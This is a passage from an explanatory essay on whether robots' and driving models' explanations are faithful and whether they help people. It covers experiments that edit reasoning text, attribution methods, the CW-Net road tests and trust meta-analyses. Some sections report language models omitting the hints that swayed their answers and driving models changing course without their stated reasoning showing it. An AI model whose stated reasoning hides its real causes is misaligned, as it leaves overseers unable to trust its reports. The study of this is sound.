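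Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison with drugs. Anyone can take an aspirin, but only a specialist may operate an X-ray machine, because a person has to understand how it can fail in order to control those failures. The shuttle's remote operator is like the specialist. The passenger is more like someone taking a pill, so the sceptics' argument applies better to her than to the operator.

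Finally, a crash rate doesn't explain why a robot injured a particular person. Waymo's cars had nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. A cyclist in one of those nine may be glad of the difference, but she still doesn't know why the car hit her, and the law may give her little help in finding out.

### What each side concedes

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cinà and colleagues say that explainable AI is no substitute for rigorous evaluation, that its methods are sometimes wrong, and that people misread them. They call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy, since developers can do both. Among the sceptics, Ghassemi and colleagues allow for explanations of a model's overall behaviour, which are largely what an engineer wants. Krishnan says that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept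 of interpretability. Babic and colleagues, who think that enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare is overstated, accept, in a passage quoted by Pearson, that people may reasonably give up some accuracy for "procedural fairness".

They still disagree when a readable system would perform worse. Cinà and colleagues would decide case by case, whereas London would need solid evidence that the benefits outweighed the harm. With driverless cars, the harm can be large. A readable driving system that cut injury crashes by 70% instead of 82% would have had about 124 more injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars covered.

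## Do explanations report the real cause of a robot's action?

Giving up accuracy for an explanation makes sense only if the explanation is true. People tend to accept an explanation that sounds sensible and fits what they saw, and a false explanation can easily do both. If a robot fetches a clean mug and says it chose the mug because it was clean, an observer would see nothing to contradict this, even if the robot would have taken whichever mug was on the left.

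### Testing a stated cause with two mugs

To test an explanation, an experimenter can change the stated cause, hold everything else fixed and see whether the action changes. Suppose a table has a clean white mug on the left and a blue mug with coffee in it on the right. The robot writes "I will take the white mug because it is clean" and takes it. The experimenter then runs several versions of the scene, 20 times each because many robots choose partly at random. The results below are invented.

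| What the experimenter changes | Takes the left mug | Takes the right mug |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 1 |
| Dirties the white mug and washes the blue one | 18 | 2 |
| Swaps the mugs' positions | 18 | 2 |
| Rewrites the robot's text to "I will take the blue mug" | 3 | 17 |

The robot keeps taking the left mug when that mug is dirty, so its stated reason is false. Position determines what the robot writes, and the last row shows that this text controls the arm. An experimenter who only edited the text would correctly conclude that it affects the movement, but might wrongly assume that cleanliness does too.

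The test can also miss a real cause. If the robot accepts any mug that is clean or on the left, and the white mug is both, the robot will still accept it after the experimenter changes only one of these. The experimenter has to change both, just as Bonin and colleagues had to correct two faults before their simulated door would open. Coffee also makes a mug heavier and darker, so a robot that reacts to the coffee may be responding to weight or color rather than dirt.

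### Three kinds of error

The remark about cleanliness misdescribes the model, because cleanliness played no part in the choice. Other explanations are true of the model but false about the world. When the driverless shuttle's perception software mistakes wet asphalt for a pedestrian, "braking for a pedestrian" correctly describes the planner's reason. An explanation can also be true of one module but not of the whole robot, as when a planner's log shows a steady speed while the backup system is braking. Road tests of CW-Net, the neural planner with a readable layer, produced examples of the last two errors.

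Each error needs a different check. An observer can see that there is no pedestrian by looking at the street, and can identify which module braked by comparing logs from all the modules. Only an experiment can show that a stated reason had no influence.

Published scores for "faithfulness" sometimes mix errors about the scene with errors about the cause of the robot's action. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 300 times on 100 recorded scenes and gave its written reasoning an overall fidelity of 42.5%. Half of that score measures whether the text mentions the right people and vehicles, which tests how well it describes the scene. The researchers also counted 94 cases in which the text omitted a pedestrian, but they included anyone within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side. A pedestrian behind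 the car may have had no effect on its path, in which case a faithful explanation would not mention them.

### Heat maps and feature scores

A heat map colours each part of a camera image by its importance to a decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for an action would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Other methods blank out one patch at a time, as the shuttle's engineer did.

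When the inputs are already meaningful, such as a planner's list of objects, a method can give each one a number for how much it contributed to the output. SHAP, a popular method, adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. Suppose a planner's braking score is 0.1 with a clear, dry road, 0.5 with an object near the lane, 0.2 with a wet road and 0.9 with both. The object adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so it gets 0.55. The wet road adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so it gets 0.25. Together they add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

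In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. In another, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains the trained network should change a great deal in both cases. Gradient maps did, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the higher layers became random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in any photograph. A person checking such a map hopes to see a crisp outline of a pedestrian, so the method could look convincing while revealing little about the network's decision.

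A map that passes these checks may still not be faithful, since it can depend on the weights and highlight the wrong thing. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), which covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, as in the braking example. It is *linear* if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP and integrated gradients, another common method, have both properties.

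For example, two braking programs might respond only to how wet the road is. Both output 0.2 on a dry road, the baseline, and 0.8 on today's road. Completeness requires the method to give wetness a score of 0.6, the difference between those outputs, for both programs. But if the road gets slightly wetter, the first program's output rises to 0.9 while the second's drops to 0.3. An engineer cannot tell from the score which program she has.

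Bilodeau and colleagues showed that when the range of possible models includes such pairs, as it does with neural networks, complete and linear scores can be no better than random guessing for certain questions, including how a model responds to small changes in the current input and whether it relies on an irrelevant feature. The theorem doesn't imply that the scores always fail, and they work well for a simple weighted sum. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. For a well-defined question, the researchers recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, as the experimenter did with the mugs.

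Mayumu and colleagues prefer the same approach for driving models, partly because separate parts of the model produce the text and the path. A heat map for one of these outputs can't show whether the other depends on the same things. They also object that heat maps show only correlations. This objection is too strong for gradients, which measure how the model would respond, but only to tiny changes.

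### Accounts written from a log

Some robots use a separate language model to turn their logs into explanations. Suppose the log of the mug task has three entries: white mug detected, score 0.81; blue mug detected, score 0.78; white mug grasped. When someone asks why the robot took the white mug, the language model may answer that the mug was cleaner and easier to reach. The log shows only that the white mug's score was higher. It doesn't record what went into the score, so the language model gives reasons that people often give for choosing a mug.

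Mazzola and colleagues warn that such errors can be convincing. They distinguish made-up facts from explanations that do not reflect the system's internal reasoning. A narrator can produce the second kind even when all its facts are correct. The white mug may really have been cleaner, so checking the answer against the scene would not show that the narrator had invented the reason for the choice.

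A developer can test the language model's accounts without running the robot. If she deletes the mugs' positions from a log and the account still says which mug was closer, the model added that detail itself. If she swaps the two scores and the account stays the same, the account was not based on the scores. She can also require every sentence to cite a log entry. Love and colleagues' experiment shows that providing more logs is not enough to prevent false statements.

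### Robots that write before they move

In *embodied chain-of-thought reasoning*, which Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2024, the robot's policy writes out its reasoning step by step and then chooses a movement. Because the text feeds into that choice, it is more likely to be the real cause of the movement than an account written afterwards. People can also correct the text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zawalski's group rewrote it once per attempt, based on human feedback, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

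NVIDIA applied the idea to driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a system in which a vision-language model processes the camera images and writes a short explanation, and a second network, the "action expert", computes the car's path for about the next six seconds. Writing the explanation takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each decision. The system's successor, Alpamayo 1.5, can write "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones" along with a path of 64 points, according to NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026).

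The action expert receives information from both the images and the text, so it could follow the images and ignore the text. NVIDIA's developers tried to prevent this during training. After the model had learned to imitate examples, they rewarded a small version of it for good reasoning, as graded by another AI model. They then added a reward for paths that matched the text, and finally one for safety.

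| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Match between text and path (0–1) | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, match and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning raised the grades of the car's explanations but made them match its driving less closely. A developer who looked only at the grades would have mistakenly thought the car was becoming easier to understand.

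The reward for matching fixed this, but a match between the text and the path doesn't show that the text caused the path. They can agree because both depend on the same red light. *Do What You Say* (2025) similarly treats the problem as a gap between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements. Closing that gap would make the plan a good forecast, which is useful to people nearby, but the reason given in the plan could still be wrong.

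Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. An annotator compared 200 responses from Alpamayo models before and after reward-based training. The predicted paths often improved even when the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. Their strictest standard for faithfulness can be written, in simplified form, as

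P(action | do(text = t), scene) = P(action | text = t),

where "do" means that an experimenter puts the text t in place of whatever the model would have written. Once the text is fixed, the scene should have no further influence on the action. If the experimenter replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right whatever its cameras show.

A well-designed car should fail this test, because "nudge to the left" doesn't specify how many centimetres to move, so the action expert needs the images to steer. For a working robot, it is more useful to ask how much the text influences the action, and whether the text's meaning causes that influence.

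### What happens when researchers edit the text

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two driving models' explanations report the real cause of their actions, and found opposite results for the two. The study replaced the models' reasoning in a driving simulator and changed nothing else. As a control, it ran each model's own text through the same replacement process, and the path did not change at all.

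The first model, ORION, looked faithful at first. Its stated intention and its driving were compatible at least 74% of the time in every kind of situation tested. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road:

| Text given to ORION | How often the planned distance fell | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text from before braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
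| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text clearly affected the car, but its meaning didn't seem to matter. Of the texts the researchers wrote themselves, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual. An experimenter who only deleted the reasoning and saw the path change would have concluded that the reasoning was faithful.

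Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a stopped car shortened its planned path over the next two seconds by 39 centimetres, and text telling it to speed up lengthened the path by 8 centimetres. After about six seconds of driving with the false report still in place, the model was 20 metres behind its normal position. Yet its stated intentions often matched its driving less well than ORION's did, partly because it slowed down early and kept writing that it should slow down when it was already moving very slowly.

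A car that acts on its reasoning also acts on mistakes in it. In a simulator, Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and changed its reasoning text to state that the road was clear. The car had always stopped before this change. Afterwards, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. The effects are probably weaker on real roads, because Alpamayo had not trained on images from this simulator and may therefore have relied more on the text.

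Correcting the text can help for the same reason. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Alpamayo 1.5 approached a junction where the light for going straight was green but the arrow for its left turn was yellow. It wrote that it should proceed because of the green light. When the researchers replaced this with text about the yellow arrow, its planned path slowed towards a stop.

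They then trained a second model to spot faulty reasoning as Alpamayo wrote it and to steer the next words. The share of explanations that another AI model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 simulated drives where Alpamayo had previously strayed far from the human driver's path, collisions fell from 46 to 32. But the published rates imply that collisions rose slightly in the other 588 drives, from 98 to 104. Better reasoning seems to have helped where the driving was poor, but there is little sign that it helped elsewhere.

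Not every driving model uses its reasoning this way. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning barely changed the quality of the models' plans, but removing information about the car's own motion and route made the plans much worse. It proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

### One robot arm, two conclusions

Two groups edited the reasoning of the same robot-arm model, DeepThinkVLA, and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Trinh and colleagues tested it on ten simulated tasks in one scene, such as turning on a stove or moving a bowl. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

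| Instruction | Reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning rescued almost half of all attempts even though the instruction was still wrong. The researchers had predicted that correct reasoning would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, but the gap was 38 points, so the instruction also influenced the arm directly. The researchers did not test a wrong instruction with no reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from removing misleading text.

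Karnik and colleagues found hardly any benefit from correcting the same model. Their method raised the accuracy of the model's statements about whether it was holding an object from 69% to 90%, but the share of tasks the model completed went from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a smaller test of 100 attempts per version, the model succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 89 with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no reasoning. It also succeeded 91 times when the stated action was reversed, for example from "grasp" to "release". These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

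The two results are consistent if the arm uses the text mainly to identify the object. In Trinh and colleagues' ten tasks, the same scene was compatible with every goal, so the robot could determine what to do only from words. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact and used a wider mix of tasks, including many where the scene largely determines the goal. When Trinh and colleagues corrupted the reasoning in other sets of tasks, success fell by only 3 to 6 points.

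The text was much less accurate about the gripper. When DeepThinkVLA wrote that it would grasp or release something, its fingers moved as stated in 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15% and stayed nearly still in the rest. Staying still may sometimes be reasonable, because the arm might still be approaching the object, but moving the opposite way is harder to justify. A reader could learn from the text which mug the robot was reaching for, but should not rely on it when deciding whether to put a hand near the gripper.

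### Causes that never reach the text

Editing a robot's written reasoning shows whether the robot uses what it wrote, but not what it left out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested for omissions in language models that answer questions. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A, and selected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint had evidently influenced those answers, so an honest explanation would include it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

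These percentages depend heavily on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, but the study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and may have tested a different version of the model. Neither figure can be applied to robots, but researchers could run a similar experiment on them. They could put a bright sticker on one mug, find the trials in which it changes the robot's choice, and count how often the robot mentions the sticker.

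Mayumu and colleagues ran a similar test on Alpamayo-R1, blurring the front camera image and covering a tenth of it. Both the path and the explanation changed in 221 of 265 valid tests. In another 38, only the path changed. The researchers call this a "silent failure" because anyone monitoring the text would not have noticed the change.

The 221 cases are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. In 88 of the 100 scenes, the explanation also varied between runs when the researchers changed only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The blur may therefore not have caused some of the changes that followed it. To isolate the blur's effect, an experimenter needs to know how much the text and path vary when the image stays the same.

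Foutter and colleagues made more specific changes to the scene, using image-editing software to create rare situations and versions of them with a key feature altered, such as a road with and without a fallen tree. If a car explains that it is changing lanes because of the tree, it should drive straight on when the tree is removed. They trained a driving model with a critic called Pinocchio, which checks whether the description fits the scene, each step follows from the last and the path fits the reasoning. The resulting model responded to such changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. Foutter and colleagues point out that an explanation can pass all of these checks and still be a rationalisation, because the model may have computed its path in a way the explanation doesn't describe.

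### Changing the model from the inside

Many vision-language-action models write no reasoning, and those that do may leave out what matters. Some researchers therefore look for causes in the network's internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examines small units inside the network. When a unit is active, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's running state. The researchers compare these patterns with the ones the model uses to represent words. If a unit's pattern is close to those for "fast" and "quick", they label it a speed unit.

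They then check the label by forcing the unit on while the robot works. In effect, this replaces the network's state h with

h + αv,

where v is the unit's pattern and α sets how strongly the researchers push. With this method, they found internal patterns for speed and direction that affected the choice of movement, and they could alter a robot's behaviour as it ran without retraining it.

*Activation patching* finds where in a network a piece of information takes effect. In the mug task, a researcher could run the model with the instruction "take the white mug" and save its internal activity. She would then run it with "take the blue mug" and copy in the saved activity from one layer. If the robot now reaches for the white mug, that layer carried information that helped determine the choice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies this technique to two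 robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, to trace how the parts that generate movement process altered instructions.

These methods can locate a fault that a written explanation would hide. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's activity, and found that the link between instructions and objects was more than 99% recoverable. The study concludes that the fault lay later, in the part of the network that produces the action. If such a robot wrote "I have found the white mug" and then grabbed the blue one, the sentence would be true of one part of the network but would not explain the mistake.

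A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Forcing a unit on may make the arm speed up even if that unit had nothing to do with an earlier fast movement. To explain the earlier movement, a researcher has to recreate it, switch the unit off and see whether the arm slows down. The unit's label may also be incomplete, because a unit that affects speed can affect other things.

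If the shuttle ran on a single large network, its engineer could use this approach on the wet asphalt. Blanking out the patch in the camera image would show that it triggers the brakes, but not what the network treats it as. If she found the network's internal pattern for pedestrians and the simulated shuttle drove on when she suppressed it, she would have good evidence that the network was treating the patch as a person. She would also need to check that suppressing other patterns of similar strength did not have the same effect.

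## Do explanations help people predict a robot and know when to rely on it?

A faithful explanation is useful to a driver or an operator only if it teaches them something, such as what the robot will do next or when to depend on it. People can learn to predict a robot without learning when to depend on it. An operator who knows that the driverless shuttle brakes at wet patches can predict its behaviour well, but on a wet street he still has to work out whether somebody is also in the road.

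The most realistic evidence about prediction comes from a self-driving car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) presents CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), which researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built and tested on one of Motional's cars. *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026.

### Inside CW-Net

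The car's original planner is a neural network. It condenses the data from the cameras and laser scanners into a long list of numbers, uses the list to give a reward to each path the car could follow, and picks the path with the highest reward. In simplified notation, it computes

z = f(x), then r = L(z),

where x is the sensor data, z is the list of numbers and r contains the rewards. Nobody can read z directly. CW-Net keeps f but replaces the last layer, L, with two steps:

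c = g(z), then r = h(c).

The first step, g, is a *concept classifier* that turns the unreadable numbers into scores for concepts people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second step, h, is a new reward layer that receives only those scores. Anything about the scene that influences the choice of path therefore has to pass through the concepts, which is not guaranteed when a narrator explains the choice from a log afterwards.

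A toy version with invented numbers shows how this produces an explanation. Suppose the car can only brake or drive on. Driving on always has a reward of 1, and

reward for braking = 2 × (approaching stopped vehicle) + 0.2 × (close to cyclist).

If the scores are 0.7 for the stopped vehicle and 0.9 for the cyclist, braking has a reward of 1.58 and the car brakes. The reward would still be 1.4 if the cyclist's score were set to zero, so the car would still brake. If the stopped vehicle's score were set to zero instead, the reward would fall to 0.18 and the car would drive on. The stopped vehicle therefore caused the braking, even though the cyclist had the higher score.

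A display that showed only the highest score would mislead the driver here, because the guarantee covers the whole set of scores. But a person in a moving car can read only one or two of them. Kenny and colleagues had a related problem on the road, and dropped a fourth test case because the concept on the display had not caused the braking.

The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million examples of driving scenes with several labelled concepts in each, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also trained the new system to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article for Motional, that CW-Net's driving differed from that of leading algorithms by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the concept layer reduces performance only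 slightly. But the new planner may still choose differently from the original in some scenes, so the concepts that explain its decisions may not explain the original's.

The classifier also often reports concepts that are not present in the scene. The preprint gives its precision as 23%, so less than a quarter of its reports were correct. Low precision is common for rare events. Suppose cyclists are close to the car in 1% of scenes, and the classifier detects 90% of them but also raises a false alarm in 3% of the other scenes. It will then report a cyclist correctly in 0.9% of all scenes and wrongly in almost 3%, which gives a precision of 23%.

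That would be a poor instrument for finding out what is on the road, but it can show a driver what the planner is responding to. False reports can be the most valuable for this purpose, because the planner acts on them too.

### Three tests on the road

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

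The two beliefs lead to different predictions. If the cone were the cause, the car should drive on once somebody removes it, and it should stop for similar cones elsewhere. If the cause is a phantom vehicle, the car should stop at this spot with or without the cone, and cones on other streets don't help the driver predict a stop. Removing the cone refuted the first belief, and an engineer could have done that without CW-Net. The display then provided a better belief, which would otherwise have taken many more experiments to find.

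In the second test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had detected the cyclist and stopped the car. The display indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. MIT News reports that the planner's path would have caused a collision, and that the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over when it came too close. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the display, before the follow-up analysis established what was braking the car.

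This result is the most striking because the car's behaviour gave no hint of the fault. A driver who judged the planner only by its behaviour would have trusted it a little more after each successful stop. The explanation lowered trust in a faulty component, which is what Lee and See said a good design should do. But the driver had to notice that a concept was missing from the display, which is probably harder than reading one that is there.

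The third test, with parked vehicles, gives weaker support for the design. The researchers ran the concept classifier alongside the original planner instead of using the concepts to choose the path, so the concepts were a post-hoc explanation and may not have influenced the decision. They could still have helped the driver, because prediction needs only a reliable association, like the one between rain and the shuttle's braking.

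Only a few drivers took part in these tests. They were professionals on a private track who met each situation repeatedly and had time to read a display. Motional also chose an older, experimental planner that, in Tomov's words, "has notable gaps", so there were faults for the explanations to reveal. The three episodes are still just as informative about what an explanation can do, but we can't learn from them how often a driver would benefit in ordinary traffic, or whether drivers with the display would have fewer collisions.

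### The online studies

For the preprint, Kenny and colleagues recruited a larger group of 120 participants online and measured how much they agreed with a wrong account of the car's behaviour, such as one that blames the cone. Agreement averaged 5.46 without explanations and 3.37 with them.

That is a large difference, but rejecting a wrong explanation is easier than understanding the right one. A person who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" has an alternative to the cone explanation, and can rate the cone lower without being able to predict what the car will do at the next junction. A stricter test would hide the explanation, show a new scene and ask for a prediction, as Edmonds and colleagues did with their bottle-opening robot.

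According to MIT News, the published version includes larger online studies, based on real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, in which explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict how the car would behave. The participants were not driving, so the studies tested their understanding of the car and not what they would do at the wheel.

### When explanations slow people down

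Reading an explanation takes attention away from the task. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) measured this drawback separately from the benefit of explanations. Their robot was a simulated teammate in the video game Minecraft. It gathered materials and made parts while a person gathered materials and built a four-level house from 89 objects. The two could share supplies through a chest but could not talk.

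The teammate chose its actions with small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. One version of the game gave the player no explanation. Another showed the teammate's current decision in a short phrase. The third showed the whole tree with the active branches highlighted, so the player could work out what the teammate would do if circumstances changed. All players could also see the game from the teammate's point of view.

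In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each version. Every two minutes, the researchers blanked the screen and asked multiple-choice questions about what was happening, how the teammate made decisions and what it would do next. In the second experiment, 30 other people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of the game, built the house with the teammate against the clock. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 17 faster and 13 slower builders by how long each had taken to build the house alone.

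| Compared with no explanation | Short phrase | Full decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers' knowledge of what was happening | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Viewers' understanding of how the teammate decided | Better | Better |
| Viewers' ability to predict it | No significant gain | Better |
| Slower builders' time to finish | Shorter | No significant gain |
| Faster builders' time to finish | Longer, with both versions combined | Longer, with both versions combined |

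The decision tree was the only explanation that made viewers better at predicting the teammate, but it didn't help anyone finish sooner. Unlike the viewers, who only had to watch, the builders had to look away from a house they were racing to complete, and the slower ones could use only a phrase. Faster builders did worse when they saw the teammate's inferences about their behaviour as well as its plan. Paleja and colleagues suggest that a cooperative teammate already behaved much as experienced players expected, so reading the explanation took them time and taught them little.

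Players' opinions of their teammates did not match their results. As a group, they rated the teammate with the decision tree as more intelligent and a more positive teammate than the one with no explanation, even though all three teammates ran the same program. If a company chose a display by asking its fastest workers which they preferred, it could easily choose one that slows them down.

The split between faster and slower builders needs some caution, because the researchers made it after noticing two clusters in data from only 13 people, mostly students aged about 20. But the pattern is plausible, and it matters for control rooms, where the newest and most experienced operators usually look at the same screen.

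### What DARPA learned from 12,700 people

DARPA's programme, which set out to test explanations on users, involved about 12,700 participants. According to Turek, 10,800 worked through a study unsupervised, typically online, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. In his slides, he draws six lessons from the studies and gives the direction of the results, but no effect sizes.

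Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Results could change over time, as in Rosenthal and Carter's robot study.

The last lesson concerned "advisable" systems, which accept a rule in words from the user and change their behaviour. This raised trust significantly more than explanations alone. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the idea to self-driving cars. With such a system, the shuttle's operator, after learning about the wet asphalt, could tell the software what to do about it and would not have to remember the fault at every stop. Someone would then have to check that the new rule didn't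 make the shuttle ignore real pedestrians.

One of the programme's medical studies shows why predicting software's answers and knowing when to rely on them are different skills. The software looked for collapsed lungs in scans and explained each answer with examples from its training data. Radiologists became better at predicting the software's answer than the patient's condition. That is a success if the aim is to understand the software, but a radiologist who can predict its answer without knowing whether the lung has collapsed can't tell whether to accept that answer.

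### The average effect on trust

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, cover explanations in AI generally. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Elsewhere in the paper they report 0.194 (0.174 to 0.210), a difference too small to matter in practice.

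A correlation of this size is weak. Its square, the share of variation in trust associated with variation in explainability, is about 4%. The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. If Atf and Lewis's estimate of that variation is accurate, the true correlation in most settings would lie between about 0.01, which is almost no link, and 0.38, which is a clear one.

The correlation does not show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may also judge it easier to understand. It also does not measure whether the trust was deserved. Explanations that made people trust good systems more and bad systems less would be the best by the standard of calibrated trust, but they could produce a correlation near zero.

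### The average effect on decisions

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) asked the more useful question of whether people make better decisions. Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong, some with AI advice and some without.

The results are standardised differences, meaning the gain divided by the spread (standard deviation) of people's scores. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of five points.

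| Comparison | Effect on correct decisions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, against no AI help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

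The first row overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes the benefit of the advice. The second row isolates the effect of the explanation. With a standard deviation of ten points, that effect is about one extra correct decision in a hundred. A random person who received explanations with the advice would do better than a random person who received only the advice about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

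Even that effect may be overstated. Haag graded each study for flaws such as unclear random assignment, missing analysis plans and the removal of many participants from the results. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, and without the four riskiest studies the overall effect was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for highlighting the most important inputs, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for contrastive explanations.

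Some studies behind this small average found large gains and others found losses, but the results vary less than the field's many contradictory papers would suggest. When Haag removed five unusual results from the 68 comparisons, the average rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, and most of the disagreement between studies disappeared.

### How much of this applies to robots

Very little of the pooled evidence comes from robots. Atf and Lewis's breakdown of their 90 studies has no category for robots. The studies Haag pooled asked people to judge whether a hotel review was fake, a mushroom edible, a strawberry rotten or a borrower likely to repay, and none involved a robot. Haag also excluded studies that asked people to predict what the AI would say, so the meta-analysis doesn't show whether explanations help with prediction. It measured only whether people's answers were correct, so it would miss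 delays like the one Paleja and colleagues found.

Explanations from some robots may bring larger benefits because they add information that a person could not get by looking harder. In many of Haag's tasks, the person and the software had the same information, such as a hotel review in which the explanation highlighted a few words. Wang and colleagues' scouting robot, however, told its partner what its sensors had registered inside a building the partner had not yet entered, and CW-Net revealed a phantom vehicle that existed only in the planner.

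There is also reason to discount the robot results, since most come from one or two small experiments and some have flaws that were associated with larger effects in Haag's analysis. Haag treated the exclusion of more than 10% of participants as a warning sign, and Wang and colleagues' study exceeded that limit in the groups that received the successful explanations. Haag would have excluded Paleja and colleagues' building experiment because each person played with all three versions and could carry over what they had learned from one to the next. The experiment randomized the order, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

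My reading would be too kind to robots if it took the first reason and ignored the second.

### Deciding before the robot acts

The studies that Haag pooled also differ from most uses of a robot in that people saw the AI's answer before accepting or rejecting it. Someone who sends a robot to unload a dishwasher has to decide whether to rely on it before it has done anything.

The trivia tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* included both kinds of decision. In one part, AI teammates could buzz in and answer on their own, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. The 23 human players, all experienced at trivia, could silence an AI for the rest of a game but could not see its answers in advance. Eight of the nine teams scored more by doing this than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and the teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. An AI's recent accuracy was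 the best predictor of whether players silenced it, but they made 73% of these decisions later than was ideal.

In the other part, players saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation. When the AI and the humans disagreed, choosing by the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than guessing. Players were also persuaded by explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs that the answer was right.

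These players judged an AI fairly well from its record and less well from what it reported about itself. They were enthusiasts in a trivia tournament, but a robot's owner could use a record in the same way. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people consider whether they want a robot arm to pour corn from a bowl into a pan at home. They learn that the robot estimates its chance of success at 80%, that it succeeded at a similar task, pouring milk, in three of five attempts, and that when it failed, it knocked over the carton and could not pick it up again.

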